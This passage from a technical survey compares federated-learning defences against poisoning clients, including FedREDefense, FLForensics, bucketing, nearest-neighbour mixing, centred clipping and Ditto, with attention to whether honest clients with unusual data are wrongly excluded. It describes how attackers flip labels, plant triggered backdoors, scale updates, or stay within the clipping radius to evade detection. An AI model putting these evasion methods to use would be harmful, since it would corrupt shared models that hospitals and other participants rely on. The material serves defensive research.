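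But training lasted only 50 rounds at a low learning rate, and 84% accuracy is poor for MNIST, so the model was probably still far from the optimum. Honest updates would keep pointing the same way at that stage. Closer to the optimum, they consist more of noise and may reverse direction more often. Gangwal and colleagues report accuracy and average trust scores, but not how many honest clients KeTS removed.

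Gangwal and colleagues also tested attackers that start or stop attacking partway through training. KeTS caught both because their updates changed direction abruptly. An honest hospital that replaces its scanner or opens a new ward could cause a similar change. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that KeTS would treat clients that flip labels as honest, because these clients train consistently on bad data. They suggest adding the median or the trimmed mean for such attacks, but those rules would again lose unusual data.

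### AdaAggRL and simulated client data

AdaAggRL, a 2025 method, compares what a client's data seem to be from one round to the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, have the server look for 16 artificial images that would produce the client's update if a model trained on them. A separate, already trained network turns these images into representations. The server then computes four scores for each client:

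- how well the artificial images reproduce the update
- how similar they are to the client's earlier artificial images
- how similar they are to the average over all clients in the round
- how similar the client's earlier images are to that average.

The last three scores use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the server converts into a similarity of at most 1. A reinforcement-learning program sets how much each score counts and the minimum acceptable total. It learns by trial and error in a simulated federation, and its reward is the drop in the global model's error. The server gives no weight to clients whose total is below the minimum and reduces the weight of clients it has recently flagged.

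On MNIST, honest clients' artificial images stayed similar to their earlier ones under four attacks, while the attackers' images varied irregularly. Comparing a client with its own past should not harm a client whose data are unusual but stable. However, two of the four scores compare the client with the average. Suppose a common client and a rare-class client both score 0.90 for reproducing the update and 0.95 for similarity to their own past. The common client scores 0.90 on both comparisons with the average, and the rare-class client scores 0.50. With equal weights, the totals are 0.91 and 0.71, so the rare-class client's treatment depends on the weights the program learns. If few examples in the simulation belong to the rare class, losing them hardly changes the reward.

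The method also weakens privacy, because the server tries to reconstruct the kind of data a client trained on. Wang and colleagues say they do not need precise images, and they stop the search after 30 steps.

### FedREDefense and signs of real training

FedREDefense tests whether training on any data could have produced an update. It needs neither similar clients nor an honest majority, because it examines each client separately:

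1. The server gives each client ten synthetic images with labels, which start as noise.
2. It trains a copy of the global model on them for five steps and compares the resulting change with the client's real update.
3. It adjusts the synthetic images, their labels and the size of the training steps to bring the two closer, and repeats the process.
4. It stops when the reconstruction error falls below 0.6 or after a maximum number of attempts. If the error is still above 0.6, it expels the client permanently.

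If $\hat w_i$ is the model after the five steps, the reconstruction error is

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert (\hat w_i - w_t) - \Delta_i \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert^2}$$

An error of 0 is a perfect reconstruction. An error of 1 is no better than leaving the model unchanged.

The three-class example shows why some updates cannot be reconstructed. In each of the three output-layer updates given earlier, every column adds up to zero. This is true of any update that training produces for that layer, because the class probabilities add up to 1 and raising one class's score means lowering others. An attacker that subtracts 0.1 from all nine weights breaks this pattern. No set of photographs can produce any part of this change, so its reconstruction error is 1.

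By contrast, the server can easily reconstruct the honest cats-only client's update from a single cat image. It can also easily reconstruct the label-flipping client's update, using images of a cat labelled as a dog, a correctly labelled dog and a bird. The server adjusts the labels along with the images, and nothing in this process rules out a wrong label.

Xie and colleagues tested FedREDefense with 28 malicious clients out of 100 and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. On three datasets, the average error for honest clients was between 0.18 and 0.36. It was 0.78 to 0.83 for clients that planted backdoors and tripled their updates, and at least 0.97 for three untargeted attacks. FedREDefense caught every attacker and flagged no honest client under seven attacks. On CIFAR-10, it did the same with 72 malicious clients and with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05.

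These results are much better than those of FLTrust or FLDetector in the same tests, but they depend on the kind of attack. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect clients that train normally on poisoned data. They tested an attack that replaces every label with the next class, then a version that enlarges the update as much as it can without being detected, usually by a factor between 1 and 2. The table shows accuracy when the server averages all the updates that pass the detector.

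| Dataset | No attack | Labels changed | Labels changed, update enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.0% | 73.0% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| CINIC (an enlarged version of CIFAR-10) | 52.2% | 44.6% | 38.7% |

Xie and colleagues consider this damage limited compared with that of the strongest attacks, but it is still a loss of about 14 points on all three datasets in the last column. Limiting the length of updates raised Fashion-MNIST accuracy to 83.3% under the simpler attack, but CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 54.3%.

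FedREDefense may also miss backdoors if the attackers don't enlarge their updates. Such updates come from ordinary training on mislabelled images, so ten synthetic images may be able to reproduce them. The backdoor attacks that FedREDefense caught all tripled the length of their updates. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a backdoor without this enlargement still worked on 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger under plain averaging.

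The honest clients most at risk are those whose updates are hard to imitate with ten images and five steps. That difficulty probably depends more on the amount and variety of a client's data, the number of steps it takes and the size of the network than on how unusual its classes are. Xie and colleagues allowed more reconstruction attempts when clients trained for longer, and found no false positives with up to five passes per round.

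The original FedREDefense experiments used small networks. Dou and colleagues tested the method without any attack and found that it flagged 22% of honest clients on CIFAR-10 and 26% on Tiny-ImageNet, using ResNet-20, a deeper network. With a smaller network, it flagged 7% on MNIST and 9% on FEMNIST. It is unclear whether they adjusted the method's settings for ResNet-20, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

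When expulsion is permanent, the risk of wrongly expelling an honest client accumulates over rounds. If an honest client has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the limit in each round, the server has a 39% chance of expelling it within 500 rounds. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client only for the current round, partly to avoid losing honest clients permanently.

### FLForensics and a misclassified input

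FLForensics leaves detection until after training. Jia and colleagues assume that the model is in use and that someone has found an input $x$ that it misclassifies as label $y$ because of a backdoor or a similar attack. The server has stored the global model and the clients' updates from every tenth round. It uses them to estimate how much each client contributed to the mistake:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} \Delta_i^{t}$$

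Here $\ell(x, y; w_t)$ is the loss for giving $x$ the label $y$, so a low loss means the model is likely to make this mistake. The sum covers the stored rounds in which client $i$ took part, and $\alpha_t$ is the server's step size. A client's influence score $s_i$ is high if its updates pushed the model towards the mistake. The server first rescales all updates to the same length, so that clients do not get high scores just for sending long ones.

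Honest clients can have high scores too. If the attacker wants a trigger to make the model answer "cat", an honest client whose data is mostly cats also makes "cat" more likely for almost any input. The server therefore computes a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way but with an input unrelated to the attack, such as random noise, and the same label $y$. The honest client raises the probability of "cat" for both inputs, so both of its scores are high, while the attacker raises it mainly for the triggered input, so its second score is low. Jia and colleagues prove that the gap $s'_i - s_i$ is never larger for an attacker than for an honest client, under assumptions about how each kind of client changes the two losses.

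The server clusters the clients by their two scores and considers only clusters whose average first score is positive. It divides each cluster's average second score by its average first score, then computes the same ratio for all the clients in these clusters combined. It flags the clusters whose ratio is no higher than the overall ratio. The invented scores below show the procedure for an attack and for an ordinary mistake by the model.

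| Situation | Cluster | $s$ | $s'$ | Ratio | Overall ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 20 attackers | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.42 | Flagged |
| Attack | 10 honest clients with many cats | 6 | 7.2 | 1.20 | 0.42 | Cleared |
| Ordinary mistake | 10 honest clients with many cats | 6 | 7.2 | 1.20 | 1.04 | Cleared |
| Ordinary mistake | 8 other honest clients with many cats | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.04 | Flagged |

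The overall ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster is always at or below it, and the server would blame honest clients if the mistake was not the result of an attack. Jia and colleagues suggest that the server first check whether every cluster's ratio lies between 0.2 and 5, as in the ordinary mistake above. If so, the server concludes that the input was not part of an attack. In a test, this check was right for 48 of 50 misclassified inputs from an attack and 49 of 50 other misclassified inputs.

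In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious, and most of the datasets used the probability-based split with a share of 0.5. Across five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics flagged no honest clients in 12 of the 15 combinations and at most 3.8% in the rest. It missed at most 12.5% of attackers. With only the first score, it flagged 10% to 16% of honest clients in 13 of the 15 combinations. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, that was eight to ten of the 80 honest clients, close to the size of the group that held most examples of the target label. The second score therefore protects the honest clients it was designed for. On CIFAR-10 with a share of 0.7, FLForensics still flagged no honest clients but missed 15% of attackers.

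FLForensics was less reliable when an attack had little effect. With a trigger of only two by two pixels, the attack succeeded on 0.1% of images, and the method cleared all 20 attackers and flagged ten honest clients. Jia and colleagues argue that evading the method makes an attack less effective. That would limit the harm to the model's users, but honest clients could still be wrongly flagged.

It could also misjudge an honest client that has many inputs like $x$ with the label $y$. Suppose one hospital diagnoses a certain kind of scan differently than other hospitals do. Its updates would push the model towards that diagnosis for those scans but not for random noise, so the hospital would get a high first score and a low second score, as an attacker would. Someone would then have to examine the hospital's data or its reasons for the diagnosis.

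FLForensics does not work for untargeted attacks, since an input that the damaged model misclassifies is no more closely connected to the attack than any other. It also cannot prevent the first harm, but once the server has identified the attackers, it can retrain without them. In the CIFAR-10 test with an edge-case backdoor, retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8%, even though FLForensics had missed a tenth of the attackers. Retraining requires another full round of work from the clients or a less demanding recovery method. The server must also have kept the clients' individual updates, which take up about 15 gigabytes for 100 clients on CIFAR-10. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from collecting these updates.

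## Limiting influence without labelling anyone

The detectors described so far all classify each client as malicious or honest, or give it a trust score that can have the same effect. A server can instead limit how far any client can move the shared model, without labelling anyone. Attackers and honest clients with unusual data then both keep a little influence.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues designed bucketing to repair the medians and Krum, which can ignore much of the honest data even when nobody attacks. In every round the server shuffles the $n$ updates at random, cuts the shuffled list into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the group averages. If $\pi$ is the shuffled order, the average of group $i$ is

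$$y_i = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=(i-1)s+1}^{is} x_{\pi(k)}$$

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if any two honest updates have an expected squared distance of at most $\rho^2$, then the averages of two groups of $s$ honest clients have an expected squared distance of at most $\rho^2/s$. But the malicious share can rise from $\delta$ of the clients to $s\delta$ of the groups, because one attacker is enough to corrupt a group's average.

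With 20 clients, two of them malicious, and groups of two ($s = 2$), the rule receives ten group averages and the limit on squared distance halves. The attackers land in the same group in one round out of 19 on average. In the other rounds they corrupt two groups, so the malicious share rises from 10% of clients to 20% of groups. Groups of four would cut the limit to a quarter, but two of the five groups could be malicious. With groups of five, two of the four groups could be malicious, which no rule can withstand. Krum's guarantee with bucketing requires a malicious share below a quarter, so $s = 2$ is the largest group size it allows here.

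Averaging clients' values in small groups before taking the median helps honest clients. For example, if all 20 clients are honest, eleven send −1 and nine send +1, the average is −0.1 but the median is −1. With groups of two, many of the group averages are 0 because the two values cancel, and the median of the ten averages is 0 in 98.5% of groupings.

Bucketing helps small minorities less. If 19 clients send 0 and one sends 10, nine group averages are 0 and one is 5, so the median is still 0 in every round. A minority that sends 1 while everyone else sends 0 needs at least five of the 20 clients to affect the median, compared with ten without bucketing.

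The table shows results for the two earlier non-IID MNIST tests, from 2020 to 2022, with groups of two added. One test has rare digits and no attackers, and the other uses the mimic attack.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
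| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

Bucketing recovered most of the accuracy that the two medians lost when there was no attack. But the test images had the same imbalance, so a model could score 95.59% without recognising any of the five rarest digits.

Karimireddy and colleagues also recorded which client's update Krum selected when a few of 20 clients flipped labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always picked a malicious client. With groups of two or three, it spread its choices more evenly.

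### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing helps only on average over its random groupings. Suppose four honest clients send −1, −1, +1 and +1. Two of the three ways to pair them give averages of 0 and 0, but the third gives −1 and +1, which are as far apart as before. For any grouping, there is some set of updates that it brings no closer together. A long training run will include rounds in which the grouping fails, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds.

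Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. The server replaces each update by the average of the $n-q$ updates nearest to it, where $q$ is the number of malicious clients it wants to withstand:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-q}\sum_{j=1}^{n-q} x_{i:j}$$

Here $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest update to $x_i$, counting $x_i$ itself as the nearest. The server then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates. If the rule alone has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

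$$\kappa' = \frac{8q}{n-q}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

With one malicious client in 100, mixing lowers the coordinate-wise median's proven coefficient from 4.1 to 0.41. With two in 20, it slightly worsens the coefficient, from 5.1 to 5.4. The guarantee therefore improves only when attackers are rare, although mixing may help more than has been proven.

It did so in a 2023 experiment by Allouah and colleagues on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. They ran five attacks and reported each method's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.03% accuracy.

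| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

For every rule, mixing gave the highest worst-case accuracy. The setting was hard for bucketing because, with groups of two, malicious clients can corrupt four of the nine group averages. Under the ALIE attack, however, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.01% to 81.26%. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so they overstate every method's performance.

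An honest client with no close neighbours still gets $n-q$ neighbours, however far away they are, so its mixed update consists mostly of other clients' updates. The others leave its update out of their own mixtures if it is among the $q$ farthest from them. In the earlier example with seven clients and $q = 1$, five honest clients send 0.9 to 1.3 and an unusual honest client sends 2.5.

| Seventh client | Honest average | Median | Median after mixing | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean after mixing |
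|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, sends 1.1 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Malicious, sends 50 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Malicious, sends 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.30 |

Under the crude attack, every honest client leaves out the attacker and keeps the unusual client, so both rules return exactly the right value. When nobody attacks, the five common clients and the seventh leave out the unusual client instead, and it loses the little influence it had on the trimmed mean. Mixing labels no one, but it can still remove an honest outlier's influence. The proof by Allouah and colleagues allows for this, because it only limits how far mixing can shift the honest average.

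### Centred clipping

Centred clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. The server starts from a guess $v$, normally the previous round's combined update. It measures how far each client's update lies from $v$ and shortens any difference longer than a radius $\tau$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

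Whatever a client sends, it can move the result by at most $\tau/n$. With $n = 20$ clients and a radius of $\tau = 1$, two attackers can together shift the result by at most 0.1 per round. The server makes no pairwise comparisons, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of clients.

The radius decides how much honest data survives. The table applies one step to the same seven clients, starting from $v = 1.2$.

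| Radius | Seventh client honest, sends 1.1 (target 1.30) | Seventh client malicious, sends 50 (target 1.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 8.29 |

At a radius of 0.5, the unusual honest client and the attacker each add 0.07 to the result. A radius of 2 leaves the honest client's update intact but lets the attacker add 0.29. The method becomes the plain average when the radius is very large. If the radius is very small, only the direction of each update matters, so repeated steps converge to the geometric median.

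Centred clipping shortens distant updates instead of dropping them, so clients with rare digits still influence the model. This explains how it could keep 98.78% accuracy on the unevenly distributed digits, where the medians failed. Karimireddy and colleagues used a radius of 10 when clients sent plain gradients. If most honest updates lay within that distance of the centre, the server was in effect computing the plain average, which did equally well. The result is therefore good evidence that clipping need not lose honest data, but little evidence of how well it resists attacks. In tests with attackers, they report that centred clipping came close to ideal accuracy.

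The proven guarantee is much weaker. It applies when up to 10% of clients are malicious, and it limits the squared error to $4000\,\delta\rho^2$ once the starting guess no longer matters. At 10%, that is 400 times the limit on the squared distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to make the constant small. The right radius also depends on how far apart honest updates are, which the server doesn't know and which changes during training. They left a self-adjusting radius as an open problem.

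*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) studies limiting the length of updates before the server applies a robust rule. A fixed limit can destroy the rule's guarantee, so the method sets the limit from the updates it receives. It shortens the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest, where $k$ is $2(q/n)(n-q)$, rounded down. With 20 clients and $q = 2$, it shortens three updates. At least one of them must come from an honest client, possibly one like the cats-only client, which sends long updates. Shortening that client's update doesn't change its direction.

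Attackers can also exploit the centre. Clients receive the global model in every round and can usually work out the last combined update from how the model changed. An attacker that knows $v$ and can estimate the radius can send updates just within that distance of $v$, always in the same harmful direction, and the server will not shorten them. *Byzantines can also Learn from History: Fall of Centered Clipping in Federated Learning* (2022) challenges the method's robustness.

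Karimireddy and colleagues note that a single clipping step is compatible with secure aggregation, since the server needs only the sum of the clipped differences. But because the server cannot see individual updates, clients would have to clip their own, and the protocol would have to make them prove that they had done so.

### Momentum and the noise attackers hide in

Clipping does not stop small pushes that add up over many rounds. To expose them, each client can send its momentum, a running average of its gradients, instead of its latest gradient:

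$$m_i^{t} = (1-\beta)\,g_i^{t} + \beta\, m_i^{t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds. Honest clients' sampling noise changes direction from round to round and mostly cancels out, while a steady malicious push remains.

If the noise is independent between rounds, momentum reduces its variance to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ of the original, or one nineteenth for $\beta = 0.9$. In the earlier ALIE example, honest values for one parameter had a standard deviation of 0.20, and the attackers, who were a fifth of the clients, lowered the average by 0.06. If all of this spread were sampling noise, momentum would reduce the standard deviation to 0.046 and the attackers' effect to 0.014.

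Momentum does not reduce the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$, because a cats-only client's average over ten rounds still comes only from cat data. If the spread in the ALIE example came from differences between clients' data, the attackers could deviate from the mean as far with momentum as without it. Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough against ALIE on non-IID data and that adding bucketing helped.

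Even with IID data, the server needs to use some history. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if a server doesn't track which client sent which update across rounds, then however many rounds it runs, it can be left with an error proportional to $\delta\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the sampling noise. Momentum provably solves this if the same clients are malicious throughout. If attackers could change identity every round, no algorithm could avoid the error.

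*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes momentum as the leading approach but notes that a client's past misbehaviour can affect its messages after it becomes honest. With $\beta = 0.9$, about 35% of a corrupted momentum remains after ten rounds. Momentum also works better for hospitals that take part in every round than for phones that may be drawn once a month, because a phone's stored average would come from much older models.

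### Personal models with Ditto

All these methods produce one model for everyone, and an unusual client may need a different one. In Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, each client trains a second model $v_k$, which it keeps for itself, by minimising

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w^*\rVert^2$$

Here $F_k$ is the error on the client's own data and $w^*$ is the global model. The second term pulls the personal model towards the global one. With $\lambda = 0$ the client learns only from its own data, and with a very large $\lambda$ it adopts the global model. The client sends the server the same kind of update as before, so the server can use any aggregation rule.

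In the ten-client example, a server that ignores the two clients who favour $w = 2.5$ gets $w = 0$. If the two are honest, each one's personal model is $2.5/(1+\lambda)$, which is 1.25 for $\lambda = 1$ and 2.27 for $\lambda = 0.1$. If they are malicious, nobody else uses their personal models. The server still can't tell which is true, but personal models reduce the harm to honest clients it wrongly ignores.

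A small $\lambda$ has its own cost, because a client with little data then learns partly from noise. Li and colleagues work out the best value for a problem in which each client estimates one number. Without attackers it is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in a single example, $n$ is here the number of examples per client and $\tau^2$ is the variance between clients' true values. A client should rely more on the global model when its own data are few or noisy, and less when clients differ widely. Attackers lower the best value further. With ten clients and $\sigma^2/n = \tau^2 = 0.1$, it is 1 without attackers, but about 0.3 if two malicious clients' values have a variance of 10.1.

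In the 2020 experiments, malicious clients trained on random labels, sent random parameters, or enlarged their updates to replace the global model. The table shows average accuracy on honest clients' own test data for two of these attacks.

| Dataset and malicious clients | Global model | Own data only | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% with random labels | 89.7% | 87.4% | 94.4% |
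| Fashion-MNIST, 20% replacing the model | 55.1% | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50% replacing the model | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| FEMNIST, none | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| FEMNIST, 20% with random labels | 77.3% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| FEMNIST, 20% replacing the model | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

Ditto did better than the global model in every row, but under the strongest replacement attacks it did no better than clients training alone. When 10% of FEMNIST clients attacked this way, limiting the length of updates at the server raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%. With 20% attacking, it raised accuracy by only about two points.

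The same tests support the concern that fairness methods such as q-FFL help attackers. TERM, an improved version of q-FFL, also gives more weight to clients with high errors. When 20% of FEMNIST clients had random labels, TERM's accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 77.3% for the plain global model.

Li and colleagues let each client choose $\lambda$ using its own validation data, but from a lower range when the attack was strong. They assumed that clients could tell when an attack was strong, so a small part of the detection problem remains. Each client also trained its personal model alongside the global one. When 20% of clients carried out a replacement attack, this worked better than adapting the finished global model, perhaps because the personal models had learned from earlier, less damaged versions of it.

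Li and colleagues did not test Ditto against backdoors, leaving them for future work. Ditto has no obvious protection against them. An honest client's data contain no triggered images, so removing the backdoor would not lower the client's error, while the pull towards the global model may carry the backdoor into the client's personal model. A weaker pull reduces this risk but also reduces the benefit of shared training.

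Personal models also keep rare knowledge with the client that has it. If only one clinic has seen a disease and the server leaves its updates out of the global model, that clinic's personal model may still recognise the disease, but a patient with the same disease at another clinic gets no benefit.

### What an outlier and an attacker keep

The ten-client example can be used to compare limiting influence with exclusion. Each client sends its full gradient, and training runs until the global model stops changing. The error is the distance between this final model and the best model for all honest clients. The best model is 0.5 if the two unusual clients are honest and 0 if they are malicious. The last column gives the final model if the two send $w - 100$ instead of $w - 2.5$.

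| How the server combines the gradients | Final model | Error if the two are honest | Error if the two are malicious | Final model if they send $w - 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Excluding the two clients | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Median, alone or after bucketing in pairs or mixing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Centred clipping, radius 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For two clients in ten, bucketing and mixing with the median have the same result as exclusion, leaving both honest outliers and attackers with no influence on the global model. Centred clipping with a radius of 1 gives both groups half the influence they would have under plain averaging, which happens to be the compromise that minimises the larger of the two errors. For a radius $\tau$ of up to 2, the final model is $\tau/4$, so by choosing $\tau$ the operator sets both how much an honest minority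 can contribute and how much an attacker can distort the model.

Clipping is therefore most useful when losing a client's data would be harmful but a small lasting distortion would be tolerable. It also weakens attacks that multiply an update to replace the whole model in one round. But an attacker that exclusion would have removed permanently can still influence the model in every round it joins, and small, repeated changes may be enough to plant a backdoor.

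## How far the published tests can be trusted

Most papers judge a defence by the final model's accuracy and by how often a backdoor works. Neither measure shows which honest clients the server left out. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that only 4% measured how well the model worked for individual clients.

The table compares the main tests of nine methods from the earlier sections.

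| Method | Clients | Malicious share | Uneven data | Main results count honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 10 | 30% | Mild label split | No |
| FedCC | 10 | 10–40% | Dirichlet, 0.2 | No |
| GeminiGuard | 100 | 20% | Five kinds | No |
| BoBa | 50 | 10% | Mild label split | No |
| GShield | 50 | 5–25% | Dirichlet, 0.5 | No |
| KeTS | 100 | 20% | Dirichlet, 0.5 | No |
| FedCLEAN | 100 | 30% | Two classes each, or Dirichlet, 1 | Yes |
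| FedREDefense | 100 | 28% | Dirichlet, 0.1 | Yes |
| FLForensics | 100 | 20% | Mostly probability-based, 0.5 | Yes |

Even the three methods with counts give averages over all honest clients, which can't show whether the errors fell on clients with unusual data.

Dou and colleagues also measured fairness with equalized odds, a score for how much a model's error rates differ between groups (lower is fairer). Plain averaging scored 0.79 on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, even without an attack. An unfair model is therefore weak evidence that a defence excluded someone, unless the same test includes a run without the defence.

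### False positives when attackers are rare

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FedRoLA*, propose a defence that compares updates layer by layer. They report that it catches 92.8% of malicious clients, with 6.4% false positives. If 6.4% is the share of honest clients that the server flags, the honest share of all flagged clients is

$$\frac{0.064\,(1-\delta)}{0.064\,(1-\delta) + 0.928\,\delta}$$

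where $\delta$ is the malicious fraction. The table shows the expected numbers. They are calculations, not experimental results, and they assume that both rates stay the same however many attackers there are.

| Malicious clients | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 | 18.6 | 5.1 | 22% |
| 10 in 100 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 87% |
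| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 63.9 | 99% |
| None in 100 | 0 | 6.4 | 100% |

With 10% malicious clients, most of those flagged are attackers. With 1%, nearly nine in ten are honest, although the detector is no worse.

The harm also depends on whether the server flags the same honest clients repeatedly. Suppose it flags 6.4% of 90 honest clients in each of 100 rounds. If it picks them at random, each client misses about six rounds, which hardly matters, but if it picks the same ones every time, about six clients contribute nothing to the model. Rance and Svoboda found that Krum ranked certain honest clients low round after round, which suggests that repeated errors are a real risk.

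An average can also hide this. Suppose 80 of the 90 clients have common data and ten have rare data. If the server flags 1% of the first group and half of the second, the overall rate is only 6.4%.

Small tests cannot establish very low false positive rates. Suppose a method flags none of 90 honest clients. If 3.3% of such clients were prone to false positives, a random sample of 90 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Running more rounds with the same 90 clients wouldn't rule out that possibility. If one client in a hundred is malicious and the operator wants at most a tenth of flagged clients to be honest, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.1%. Showing a rate that low with the same confidence would take about 3,000 honest clients and no false positives.

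### Simulated and natural differences between clients

Khan and colleagues found that about half of the papers they surveyed used IID data and about 30% relied on MNIST alone. When they tested the trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST with federated averaging, but by up to about 50% on CIFAR-10. A good result on MNIST may therefore reflect the task more than the defence.

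Papers that do use uneven data usually test only one or two kinds. Lyu and colleagues list eleven earlier defences, of which seven were tested on one kind of uneven split and four on two. Eight of the eleven were tested on the probability-based split, and none on feature noise or quantity skew.

The choice of data split can change how well a defence appears to work. FLAME, which clusters updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise, was one of the defences tested only on a probability-based split. When Lyu and colleagues ran it on Fashion-MNIST against the Neurotoxin backdoor, the attack succeeded on 0.8% of triggered images with that split and on 41.7% with two labels per client. They were promoting a competing method and may not have tuned FLAME for each split, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

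The probability-based split also makes honest outliers easier to tell from attackers. With 100 clients and ten groups, each client has about nine others with nearly the same mix of classes, and all clients hold about the same amount of data. A Dirichlet split varies both the classes and the amounts, so a client may have no close counterpart. Khan and colleagues compared the two splits on Fashion-MNIST using the trimmed mean. At the most uneven settings, accuracy without an attack was 84% with the probability-based split and 86% with the Dirichlet split. Under the same untargeted attack, accuracy was 75% with the probability-based split and 59% with the Dirichlet split. Low false positive rates measured on the probability-based split, such as those of FLForensics, may not hold for a client whose data resemble no other client's.

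Some datasets are already divided by real source. FEMNIST, for example, contains characters from about 3,400 writers, and each writer can be treated as a client. Only a fifth of the surveyed papers used FEMNIST. SafeFL and Ditto were among the methods tested on it. The FedGT experiments divided skin images mainly by imaging system.

Khan and colleagues found that FLDetector made no errors on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, even after they added small disturbances to the images or labels. When they ran it with 300 FEMNIST writers, 60 of them malicious, it missed every attacker and flagged no honest clients. Dou and colleagues found that it flagged 37% of honest FEMNIST clients when nobody attacked. The two experiments used different settings, so both results may be right, but an operator could not have used one to predict the other.

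The tests also provide little evidence about large models. Of the eleven earlier defences, only FLAME and FreqFed were tested on text as well as images. The largest network in GeminiGuard's tests, ResNet-50, has about 25 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Results for image classifiers may not hold for language models that clients fine-tune with LoRA, where both poisoning and honest differences in data shift the B matrix.

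### Benchmarks that rerun many defences

Results are hard to compare across papers that use different data, attacks and settings. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences under common conditions. The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with data split among clients either IID or by a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, and two ways of training. Every client took part in every round.

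The table shows some of their results for training with several local steps per round. Each figure is the average accuracy across eight model-poisoning attacks. DnC, short for "divide and conquer", finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes the updates farthest along it.

| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1% | 56.5% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
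| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Krum with bucketing | 45.9% | 29.5% | 54.3% | 44.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 72.7% | 70.8% |
| DnC | 97.6% | 74.5% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLAME | 85.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% | 68.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is almost no robust defence for non-IID data, but this is too broad for this way of training, at least for attacks on overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the median, FLTrust and DnC lost two points or less when the data became uneven. The MNIST results do support the conclusion, since most methods lost 15 points or more.

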